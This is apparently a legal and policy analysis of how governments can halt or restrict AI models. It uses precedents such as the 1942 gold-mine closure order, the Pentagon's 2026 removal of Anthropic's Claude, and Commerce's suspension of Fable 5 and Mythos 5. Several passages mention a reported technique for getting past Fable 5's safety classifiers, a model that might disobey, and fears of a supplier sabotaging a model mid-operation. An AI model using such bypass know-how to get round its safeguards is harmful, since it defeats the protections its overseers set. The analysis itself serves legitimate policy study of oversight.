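The best precedent for halting an industry by controlling its supplies is an order from October 1942. The War Production Board, which directed American industry during the war, decided to close the gold mines because copper mines were short of machinery and skilled miners. The order was based partly on the Second War Powers Act of 1942. Mehra notes that the Defense Production Act's priority and allocation provisions were modeled on that act.

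The text of the order, Limitation Order L-208, appears in FindLaw's copy of the later Supreme Court case. It told mines to begin closing immediately, barred them from breaking new ore after seven days and stopped nearly all other work after sixty. Several kinds of work could continue:

- Mines that already held a serial number under an earlier priority order did not count as "nonessential". In general, these also produced metals that the war effort needed.
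- Small underground mines could continue if they had produced no more than 1,200 tons of ore in 1941 and now stayed within 100 tons a month. Small surface workings had similar limits.
- Closed mines could do the minimum work needed to maintain buildings and equipment and to keep tunnels safe.
- Their mills and machine shops could still fill orders with a high enough war priority.

Any owner who faced "exceptional and unreasonable hardship" could also appeal to the board by letter. The order combined a list of approved mines, a class exemption, a transition period and a waiver in about a page. The small-mine exemption also capped production so that owners could not use the exemption to expand. An AI order that exempted small developers would need a similar cap on how much computing they could use.

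*Order L-208* (McKinney, 2018), a history of the closure, describes how officials settled these terms. Wilbur Nelson, head of the board's mining branch, was sceptical of closing the mines but had to help draft the order. He argued for skeleton crews and for keeping open the mines that supplied smelters with ore used to process copper. Closing those mines might have reduced the supply of copper, which the order was supposed to increase. After meeting angry mine owners, Nelson said that a new draft would give them six months to close. The next day, the War Department demanded immediate closure.

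The maintenance exemption was too narrow for some mines. The Idaho Maryland Mine in California spent $75,000 a month on upkeep, but swelling rock still crushed its timbers. In May 1943, the board let it employ up to 200 men, all over forty, and mine 7,800 tons a month to help cover the cost. By then the mine was too damaged to produce that much. A halted AI developer could face a similar problem if it had to keep guarding a model's weights after losing the revenue from serving it. Letting it serve a few approved customers might pay for the guards but would keep the dangerous model in use.

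The board was generous with other appeals, allowing one mine to process ore that was already broken and another to extract tungsten. Even so, when the board evaluated the order a year later, it found that the benefits had been small compared with the hardship. Officials had hoped to free 4,000 or 5,000 men for copper mining, but McKinney estimates that perhaps no more than a hundred moved to mines producing strategic metals and stayed for over a year. The order remained in force until June 1945, partly because military planners feared that lifting it would signal weaker resolve.

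### Compensation and the *Central Eureka* ruling

The mine owners sued for compensation under the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. Six companies won in the Court of Claims, but the Supreme Court reversed, seven to two, in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958). Justice Burton, writing for the majority, stressed that the government had never occupied or used the mines. He reasoned that it had temporarily restricted a wasteful use of scarce equipment and labour, and that the owners' losses were incidental to lawful regulation.

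Justice Harlan dissented, arguing that the owners had lost all beneficial use of their property and that the government had obtained everything it wanted, which was for the mines to stand idle. He thought the right to payment should not depend on whether officials had planted a flag on the site.

A developer seeking compensation for a suspended model would have to show that the majority's ruling doesn't cover its case. The owner of a halted training cluster would have a weak claim if the chips could do other work. The owner of a model that nobody may run is closer to the position Harlan described, since the weights have few other uses. The ruling gives the government a reason to close a facility rather than take it over, because it would probably have to pay compensation if it ran the facility. It also makes exemptions more valuable to companies, since they may have no other relief from the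 financial loss.

In the Court of Claims case, *Central Eureka Mining Co. v. United States* (published by Cetient), Chief Judge Jones conceded in dissent that the allocation statute did not authorise a direct order to close mines. But Jones thought it did authorise the ban on using critical materials in the mines, which would have closed them anyway. By the same reasoning, a president might have more success banning the use of advanced chips for a certain kind of training than ordering a developer to shut down. Such a ban would also leave the developer's other work alone, without a separate exemption.

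### Closing communications facilities under section 706

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 gives the president the most explicit closure power of these laws. According to the text in govinfo's *Title 47—Telecommunications*, a president who proclaims any national emergency may close radio stations if national security or defence requires it. To close a "facility or station for wire communication", the president must proclaim a state or threat of war. That power ends no later than six months after the war or threat does.

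Brookings' *Donald Trump has threatened to shut down broadcasters, but can he?* (2024) applies the wire power to the networks that carry the internet and notes that the act does not define terms such as "threat of war". JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025) warns that a president can act without Congress. In *Commissioner Rosenworcel Remarks at State of the Net conference*, Rosenworcel, a member of the Federal Communications Commission, says the only other thing a president would need in practice is a supportive opinion from the attorney general.

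Congress wrote these provisions long before data centres existed. Bullock and colleagues suggest that the radio provision, which also covers certain electronic devices, might extend to computers and servers, though they considered its use unlikely. That reading is difficult because the president can close a device only if it could serve as a navigational aid beyond five miles. The wire provision applies more readily, because the act's definition of wire communication includes equipment and services incidental to transmission. This fits the cables and routers that connect a data centre to its customers, and might also fit servers that answer requests over the internet. A training cluster is harder to include, since its chips mainly exchange data with one another.

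If the president's power over wire communications covered only a data centre's connections, closing them would stop the centre from serving outside customers but could leave a training run going inside. The closure would also cut off every other tenant, and perhaps the engineers who monitor the building remotely.

Section 706 contains no exemption for hospitals or emergency services, but a president could close some facilities and leave others open. During a war, the president can also tell telecommunications carriers which messages to carry first. The Annenberg School for Communication's *Century-Old Law Could Result in Concerning Executive Control Over Mass Communications* describes research by Matthew Conaty, who warns that a president could use this power to slow particular news sites. A president could also use it to keep a hospital's traffic to an AI model moving, but this would help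 only if the model were still running.

The act draws the same distinction as *Central Eureka*. It requires the government to compensate owners for using or controlling their facilities, but not for closing them. Rep. Eshoo's *Preventing Unwarranted Communications Shutdowns Act*, a proposed bill, would require compensation for both providers and their customers after a shutdown. Applied to AI, that would cover the developer's lost revenue and a customer's costs, such as a hospital's costs in finding a replacement.

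### Constitutional objections

A developer could challenge an order under any of these laws by arguing that Congress never granted the power. In 1952, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress or the Constitution. Mehra cites that case as evidence that courts will not simply accept a president's view of presidential powers, but expects them to defer more when an order responds to a specific foreign threat. Government lawyers would therefore have a reason to describe the danger as foreign and to limit the order to foreign users, even if domestic users could do as much harm with the model.

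The free-speech objection is less settled. Rozenshtein notes that scholars disagree about whether training a model is an editorial choice protected by the First Amendment. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognised that some algorithmic selection of content is protected expression, but several justices doubted how far that principle extends. An order aimed at a model's political answers would be much more vulnerable than one aimed at its ability to break into computer networks. In January 2025, the court upheld a law requiring TikTok's sale or closure on national-security grounds. But Congress had written that law specifically for that purpose, whereas a president ordering an AI shutdown would be relying on a 1934 statute. Exemptions could also create a speech problem if officials let friendly news organisations keep using a model but cut off critical outlets.

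Due process affects when a developer gets a hearing. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), a federal appeals court considered a presidential order under the foreign-investment part of the Defense Production Act. It held that the company should have received notice, the unclassified evidence and a chance to respond before losing its property. In an emergency, a court might accept a hearing afterwards, as Pennsylvania's Supreme Court did in 2020. Rozenshtein expects a developer facing a Defense Production Act order to comply under protest, because refusal is a crime, and to ask a court within days to block it temporarily.

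### Which exemptions the law requires

| Law | What triggers it | Exemptions it requires | What officials can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEPA | Declared emergency over a foreign threat | Information, personal communications and travel; usually humanitarian donations | Licences for a class or for one applicant |
| Supply-chain rules | Undue risk from a foreign adversary's technology | The same as IEEPA | Transition periods and permitted uses |
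| Defense Production Act | Need to promote national defence | None for essential users | Priority for chosen customers |
| Section 706, wire | Proclaimed state or threat of war | None for essential users | Closure of some facilities and not others |

None of these laws requires an exemption for power grids, cyber defenders, the staff guarding a model's weights, or hospitals that pay for an AI service. IEEPA's protection for medicine covers only donations, and its protection for information would apply no more to a hospital than to a chatbot. The official who writes the order would have to add exemptions for essential users and for a safe shutdown.

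A president could also combine two laws, for example by using IEEPA to stop a model's foreign use and the Defense Production Act to make the developer keep serving American hospitals. This would protect the hospitals more firmly than an exemption alone, but the developer would have to separate them from its other customers. The model would also keep running, so the combination makes sense only if the danger comes from who is using the model rather than from the model itself.

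## The Pentagon order to remove Anthropic's models, February and March 2026

In February 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the models of Anthropic, the company that develops Claude. The cause was a contract dispute over what the military could do with Claude, and the government did not claim that any model had escaped its operators' control. To carry out the order, the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, had to decide which military users could keep using Claude while the rest stopped.

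### The dispute over permitted uses

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. By early 2026 it was the only model on the military's classified systems, where the data company Palantir hosted it, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). The terms of use for the military were looser than those for ordinary customers. They allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

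In autumn 2025, the Pentagon demanded access to Claude "for all lawful uses". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts the negotiations, largely from undisputed facts. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law had not anticipated surveillance by AI. Pentagon officials answered that the law already prohibited the uses that worried Anthropic.

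On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, the department would either designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused.

### The orders of 27 February

Trump and Hegseth announced their orders on social media, about an hour apart. Trump told every agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately but gave "Agencies like the Department of War" six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation, said Anthropic would keep serving the department for up to six months, and barred every military contractor from any commercial activity with the company.

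These orders required an immediate stop but allowed a transition period for a loosely defined class of agencies. Most civilian agencies acted without waiting to find out whether they were in that class. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude at once, and the Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access on 3 March. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's models. On 2 March, three days after the president's order, the health department was still telling staff to find out what depended on Claude and what could replace it.

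Unlike the Commerce Department's order in June, these orders were addressed to users, so Anthropic could go on serving everyone else.

On 4 March, Anthropic received formal notices under two procurement laws. Section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from military information systems. Newsmax's *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026) reports that section 4713 of title 41 can lead to a wider ban across civilian agencies after an interagency review. The government had never before publicly designated an American company under such laws, which Congress wrote to protect military systems from sabotage and infiltration.

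### The memo of 6 March and its exemption test

Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, issued the detailed instructions in a memo. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* dates it 6 March, but the California court dates it 5 March. Military units had 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all their systems. Contracting officers had 30 days to notify contractors. The contractors had to certify by the same 180-day deadline that they had stopped using the products on defence work.

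Exemptions were waivers that only Davies could grant. Units could apply for "mission-critical activities directly supporting national security operations" if "no viable alternative" existed, and they had to submit a comprehensive plan to reduce the risk. The memo reserved exemptions for "rare and extraordinary circumstances" (Alper, 2026, *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says*).

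Most of the units that relied most heavily on Claude probably met the mission-critical condition. The United States was at war with Iran, and the military was using Claude to sort and summarise intelligence reports. An intelligence unit supporting air strikes would clearly qualify, though an office that used Claude to draft newsletters would not.

"No viable alternative" was the harder condition to meet. The unit presumably had to prove it, since it was asking for the exception and knew its own work best. Davies, the chief information officer, judged whether it had, and was also one of the two officials who had recommended designating the supplier as a danger.

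The test also did not define "viable". In March, with no other model on the classified networks, almost any unit using Claude there could have argued that it had no alternative. *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) reports that a senior official told Axios in February that rival models "are just behind" for specialised government work. But human analysts could do some of the same work more slowly. If an analyst who takes days counts as a viable alternative to a model that takes minutes, hardly anyone qualifies for an exemption. A hospital applying to keep a suspended model would face the same uncertainty unless the order said how much delay or error was acceptable.

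The plan had to show different things depending on the risk it was supposed to reduce. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, had warned in an internal memo that the company might disable Claude or change the model's behaviour during combat. A plan to reduce that risk would keep the current version unchanged, test it on the unit's own tasks and have a fallback ready.

Much of that was already in place. According to evidence that the government did not rebut, Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once it was on military systems. The department and its cloud providers also tested every new version before approving it. A unit could have written much of its plan by describing these arrangements and promising not to install new versions. Such a plan would help little if the model had begun to disobey, because keeping the same version would also keep the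 fault.

### Why the most sensitive systems came first

Davies told officials to remove the models first from systems that support critical missions, such as nuclear weapons and ballistic missile defence. CBS News also lists cyber warfare among the key systems affected. This sequence makes sense if a supplier might sabotage its own model, but losing the model could also do the most harm to these same systems. The units that ran them had the least time to find a replacement, so they were the most likely to need a waiver.

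It is less certain how much they depended on Claude. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, says in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that the military used Claude more like a chatbot than an agent, and that it could not launch a weapon. A missile-defence unit that used it only to summarise reports could have gone back to reading them.

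Cyber operations probably had a better case for an exemption. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it was offering for defensive cybersecurity, and later gave government partners access. News reports cited by the California court said that the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, had begun to deploy it. MeriTalk describes how the administration tried to treat the company's cyber models separately from the dispute, even as Michael insisted that Anthropic would not remain a supplier. It is unclear whether the agency applied for an exemption. If it did not, the department in effect made an exception for one model without using its own test.

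### How the removal went

A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that installing a different model was the easy part. Staff then had to disconnect Claude from each piece of software built around it, and any replacement needed security approval before it could run on a classified network. Kahn said even installing Microsoft Office in the Pentagon could take months. Users also had to learn the new model's typical errors, and Kahn worried that they would keep checking for Claude's mistakes and miss the replacement's.

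Contractors first had to find out where they were using Claude. Software companies often build on one another's products, so a customer may not know that a program relies on an Anthropic model. Franklin Turner, a government-contracts lawyer, told Alper that contractors would also struggle to rule out that they were using Anthropic's open-source code, and predicted "a flurry of waiver requests". Trade associations told the California court that their members had lost contracts and might have to re-engineer products. More than a hundred business customers asked Anthropic about the consequences of dealing with it.

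The government later narrowed the ban in court. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, the Justice Department said that the section 3252 designation did not stop contractors from using Claude for other clients. It said they could even use Claude under a general licence to write software for a military system, unless the Department of War separately told them not to.

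Much of the 180 days passed before the instructions reached the people who had to act on them. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) reports that the Air Force did not issue its own order until 21 May. Its research laboratory wrote to contractors on 9 July, telling them to list every use of Anthropic's products by 1 August and remove all the products by 1 September. Some contractors had received earlier notice, but the rest had less than eight weeks to comply.

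The deadline for the whole department also moved. Hegseth's six months would have ended on 27 August, and Davies's first memo extended that to 2 September. On 2 April, Davies issued a nearly identical memo that restarted the 180 days and moved the deadline to 29 September. Every unit got almost four more weeks without needing a waiver. The new memo no longer called Anthropic an unacceptable supply chain risk, probably because a judge had suspended that designation a week earlier.

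Michael told reporters that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other models by 10 September. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, also quotes him as saying that Maven, the military's main intelligence platform, had switched "months ago". However, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*, in Prensa Libre, reports that people familiar with the work told the BBC that Claude was built into Maven and that the military was still using Claude in operations against Iran until about the end of September. Both accounts could be partly right if some Maven users switched before others.

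Michael called the Pentagon's earlier reliance on one model a mistake. The department had since made agreements with other suppliers, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Each new model on the classified networks made it harder for a unit to claim it had no alternative. Michael said Maven's users preferred the newer ChatGPT models to Claude. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems, but attributed the difference to the military platform's lack of agents and email access.

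In October the department announced that it "has ceased the use of Anthropic products", according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain Risk*. No exemption under Davies's test is publicly known. The October statement suggests that none was still in force by then, although the department might not disclose a waiver for a classified system.

### The lawsuits

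Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because it had to challenge the two designations separately. It argued that the government was punishing it for its public statements on AI safety, had given it no chance to respond and was misusing laws meant to stop hostile saboteurs. It also said the department was requiring it to keep supplying Claude while banning contractors from using it. The government replied that it had acted because Anthropic refused its contract terms, regardless of the company's views. It said Anthropic's restrictions could disable military systems during operations and that it could no longer trust the company.

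| | California | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal trial court | Federal appeals court |
| What Anthropic challenged | The 27 February orders and the section 3252 designation | The section 4713 designation |
| Emergency ruling | 26 March: suspended the orders and the designation | 8 April: left the designation in force |
| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic on most claims | 25 September: for the Pentagon, two to one |
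| Position in late November | Ruling in force | Request for a rehearing pending |

In California, Judge Rita Lin held that section 3252 covers covert sabotage and does not apply to a supplier that openly refuses certain uses. The government conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on contractors' other dealings with Anthropic, and that Claude posed no greater technical risk than any other "black box" model. Lin concluded that the measures were retaliation for protected speech. The day after the formal designation, Michael had written to Amodei that a deal was "very close".

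Lin also found no sign that the department had seriously considered less intrusive measures, which section 3252 requires it to do. An official who wrote exemptions into an order from the start would have better evidence of having considered such measures.

In Washington, the majority read section 4713 more broadly. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude and that the department could reasonably fear it would do so again to block work the military considered necessary. The company's good intentions did not matter, as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) explains. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with the California ruling, which concerned a different law. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a contractor that openly enforces its restrictions is not a supply chain risk, according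 to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

The courts also differed on whether Anthropic should have had a hearing first. Lin accepted that the government can act before a hearing in an emergency but found no urgency in this case. The Washington majority treated any missing steps as harmless because they would not have changed Hegseth's decision, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. A long transition period makes urgency harder to prove, because a department that keeps using a product in combat for six months will struggle to explain why it could not wait a week for the supplier's reply. An order against a dangerous model could face the same objection if it let many users keep the model for months.

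Anthropic's victory in California did not restore its military business. Lin's March ruling left the Pentagon free to choose other suppliers by lawful means, so the removal continued. The September ruling also lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its contractors' defence work, but it does not bar other federal agencies from using Claude.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to grant the request because it has reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018.

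## The Commerce Department order that took two Anthropic models offline, June 2026

On 12 June 2026, while the Pentagon was still removing Claude, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both models off for all customers the same evening. Two weeks later, the department let more than a hundred named American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the order.

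### Project Glasswing and the executive order of 2 June

Anthropic considered its most capable model, Mythos, too risky to release widely because it was unusually good at finding vulnerabilities, software flaws that an attacker can exploit. Since April, Anthropic had given a preview version to selected companies and institutions through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could repair their own systems first. According to Ruwitch's *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic’s most advanced AI model*, Cisco's head of security said the company had scanned 1.8 billion lines of code in eight weeks, work that would otherwise have taken more than eight years. By early June about 200 firms had access, according to Wingrove and Metz's *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (2026).

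On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order that would give the government a part in such choices. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". The developer of such a model may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. The stated purpose of this early access includes strengthening "the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Agencies must also make it easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to obtain security tools, including these models.

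Developers can decline to take part in the framework, and the executive order bars its use as authority for a mandatory licence. Officials had until 1 August to design the framework, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026). Anthropic released its new models a week after the signing, so there was no agreed procedure for deciding who should get them first or keep them if something went wrong.

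### The letter of 12 June

Fable 5 and Mythos 5, released on 9 June, are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic offered Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to Glasswing partners for defensive security work, and released Fable 5 to the public. Smaller AI systems called classifiers scan Fable 5's conversations and block requests that look like hacking, along with many that are probably harmless. An older model, Opus 4.8, answers the blocked requests instead.

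Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Amodei. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reprints Bloomberg's report on the letter. Until further notice, Anthropic needed a licence before providing either model "to any destination worldwide or to any ‘foreign person’ wherever located". A foreign person is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident, so the requirement covered some of Anthropic's employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for violations.

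The letter contained no class exemption for hospitals or cyber defenders and no transition period. Anthropic could apply for individual licences, but they were little use that evening because it received the letter at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday and said it had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic's Mythos Still Accessible to Early Users Despite US Shutdown Order*. Both models were off by midnight. Anthropic's other models stayed on, so most customers could fall back on them immediately.

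| Date | What happened | Customers with Fable 5 | Customers with Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic released both models | The public | Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Lutnick sent the first letter | None | None |
| 26 June | Lutnick sent a second letter | None | More than 100 named US organisations |
| 30 June | The department lifted the controls | None until the next day | The same organisations |
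| 1 July | Anthropic restored Fable 5 | The public | Approved US organisations, with talks under way on other partners |

### Why an order about foreigners stopped service to everyone

Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". An IP address shows roughly where a user is, but not their citizenship. The law firm Chamberlain Hrdlicka points out that Anthropic did not collect nationality data, partly to protect privacy, and that the shutdown could have been much smaller if it had.

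Nationality records would have solved only part of the problem, because many people may use one business's account. Anthropic would have needed every business to check its own users, which was hardly possible in 90 minutes. It knew which organisations had Mythos 5, since it had invited them, but not which of their employees were foreign.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Breaking Defense that he was using Fable 5 at five o'clock and found it offline at eight (*How the Commerce crackdown on Anthropic could impact the Pentagon*, 2026). He thinks the administration must have known that a total shutdown was the only option. If he is right, officials either wanted Americans to lose the models too or accepted that they would.

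An exemption therefore works only if the operator can distinguish exempt users from everyone else when the order takes effect. An order to suspend a model for everyone except hospitals would fail in the same way if the developer had not recorded which customers were hospitals, because the developer would have to cut off every customer and reconnect the hospitals later. Legislators could prevent this by requiring developers to label essential customers in advance. Labeling hospital accounts would intrude on privacy far less than recording every user's citizenship.

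### The disputed danger

Lutnick did not explain in his letter what had prompted the order. An administration official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that another company had found a way around the safeguards and that Anthropic had refused a request to pause the release. The official said the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, perhaps within weeks. The other company was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies some of its computing. According to Rozenshtein, David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the bypass gave users a working cyber weapon.

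Anthropic gave a very different account in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said that officials had provided only verbal evidence, that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that the vulnerabilities found this way were minor and already known. Anthropic later reported that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one attack demonstrated in Amazon's report.

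Anthropic had an interest in making the flaw look small, but it named the models it had tested, so others could check. Nearly two weeks into the shutdown, the government had still not publicly explained its concern. If Anthropic was right, the order took a tool away from defenders without denying attackers much. The company accepted that government should be able to block unsafe models, but said it should do so through a transparent process set out in statute.

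Some reports gave another reason. According to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026), officials feared that a group linked to China had used Mythos. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) describes a related worry about a Glasswing partner with Chinese ties, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company.

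These two dangers call for different exemptions. Removing one untrustworthy partner could deal with a leak while letting the other partners keep the model. If anyone can use prompts to get past the public version's safeguards, Anthropic has to repair the safeguards or restrict the model to users who can be trusted without them. The department eventually relied on selected partners for Mythos 5 and better safeguards for Fable 5.

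### What happened to Mythos Preview

Some users kept access to the earlier preview version. Dragos, which protects industrial control systems, and Cisco both confirmed that they still had it, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*. The licence requirement named Mythos 5 and Fable 5, so it probably didn't cover the preview, which served as a fallback for these companies.

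The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had been invited to join Glasswing before the order, but then learned that it would not get access. Anthropic did not explain how it decided who got access, and The Next Web objects that this left a private company to choose which security teams kept a powerful tool. Anthropic may have been cautious because giving a new foreign user a model closely related to the banned ones would have been risky while it was negotiating with the Commerce Department.

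It is also unclear how much access the NSA kept. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reports that some analysts were told they would lose Mythos. The agency's red teams, which attack government networks to find weaknesses, reportedly lost it because their authority to use it came through Glasswing. A second source said the agency might still be able to use earlier versions under separate arrangements. The order was meant to protect national security, but it appears to have interrupted some of the government's own defensive work.

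The week before the order, a presidential memorandum created a limited waiver that let agencies keep contracts with AI companies the administration considered uncooperative. Such a waiver could not restore an agency's access to Mythos 5, because Anthropic was no longer serving the model.

### The annex of 26 June

Under Lutnick's second letter, addressed to Anthropic's chief compute officer, Tom Brown, Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to the organisations in "Annex A" and their foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* quotes the exemption. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", and all other restrictions stayed in force.

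This was a named list, and the clause on foreign employees made it workable because Anthropic only had to confirm that a customer was in the annex, without checking its employees' citizenship. A Canadian engineer at a listed company could use the model again. Anthropic had not restored general service, so unlisted companies still had no access, even for their American employees.

The exemption for Anthropic's own staff was important because the shutdown could have lasted longer without it. Rozenshtein had warned that the first letter might keep researchers away from the models they needed to repair.

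More than 100 institutions were on the list, including major companies and government agencies. Anthropic described them as organisations that "operate and defend critical infrastructure", according to *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026). The list can't cover all critical infrastructure, since the sixteen federal sectors contain far more organisations. The administration did not disclose how it vetted the list or why it chose the companies on it. A source told Reuters that many were in the Fortune 500.

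Lutnick called the organisations "trusted partners" and referred to "diversion risks", meaning the risk that a model reaches someone who should not have it. Many of those approved had already been in Glasswing, according to *Anthropic wins Commerce Department clearance to restore Mythos 5* (2026) in the e-commerce newsletter Shopifreaks. Officials therefore seem to have chosen organisations largely because they trusted them to keep the model safe. The Pentagon's waiver test had instead depended on whether a unit had any alternative.

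A list based on trust suits a hacking tool, because one careless user could do great harm. It works less well for hospitals, because a rural hospital might depend heavily on a model and still be unknown to the officials writing the annex. If those officials started from Glasswing's membership, Anthropic's choices in the spring also helped determine who received an exemption in June.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers". OpenAI had just accepted a similar arrangement without a formal order. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, which it called a short-term step before wider release.

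Lutnick's second letter did not mention Fable 5, and no official publicly explained why. The most likely reason is that the reported bypass concerned Fable's safeguards, which Anthropic was still repairing. Fable was also meant for the general public, so there was no existing group of vetted users to exempt. As a result, the version with fewer safeguards came back first. This was reasonable if the danger depended mainly on who used the model, but ordinary customers had to wait for a decision with no published criteria.

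### How Fable 5 came back

Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the technique in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier stops the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, tested the old and new safeguards. Anthropic says the centre's researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

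The company also promised the government earlier access to future models, quick warnings about serious bypasses, and staff and computing for joint research. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, first on Anthropic's services and then on other companies' cloud platforms. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Lutnick as saying the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". The word "approve" fits poorly with an executive order that had disclaimed any mandatory approval four weeks earlier.

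Anthropic is also working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a scale for the severity of bypasses. It would measure how much a bypass adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attacker needs, and how easily others could find it. A government could use such a scale to decide when to exempt people. For example, a bypass that adds almost nothing to what other models offer might justify limits on only new users, while one that helps with many kinds of attack might justify suspending everyone except vetted defenders.

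### Whether using a model counts as an export

The order was based on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department control exports of civilian technology that could have military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security applies the act through regulations. Lawyers dispute whether the act and its regulations allow the bureau to restrict the use of a model that never leaves the developer's computers.

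The bureau can act quickly, without public consultation, by sending one company an "is-informed" letter, which requires it to get a licence for a particular export. Earlier letters mostly stopped American companies from supplying chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The department doesn't publish these letters, so a hospital could not check whether one exempted it.

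The letter to Anthropic cited two provisions, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One of them, Section 744.22(b) of the regulations, covers exports that carry an unacceptable risk of reaching military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. That risk does not obviously justify cutting off a programmer in Canada. The department could reply that a Chinese agency might open an account from anywhere, but Mayer Brown knows of no earlier order that used the provision so broadly.

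The other provision, section 4817(b)(1) of the act, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The act also sets out a procedure for identifying such technologies, which includes consultation between agencies and public notice. On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked Lutnick whether he had followed this procedure, what would justify restoring access, and who would decide. The Office of Rep. Liccardo published their letter as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026).

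The hardest question is whether a customer who uses a model receives an export. A copy of the weights would probably count as controlled technology, but customers only send prompts and receive answers. For foreigners inside the United States, the department relied on the "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing technology to a foreign person as sending it to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a release has traditionally meant revealing the technology itself, such as its source code, and that in 2016 the bureau said potential access was not enough to count as a release.

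In three opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau itself also treated remote use of cloud software as something other than an export. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. The bill would be largely unnecessary if the department already had that power.

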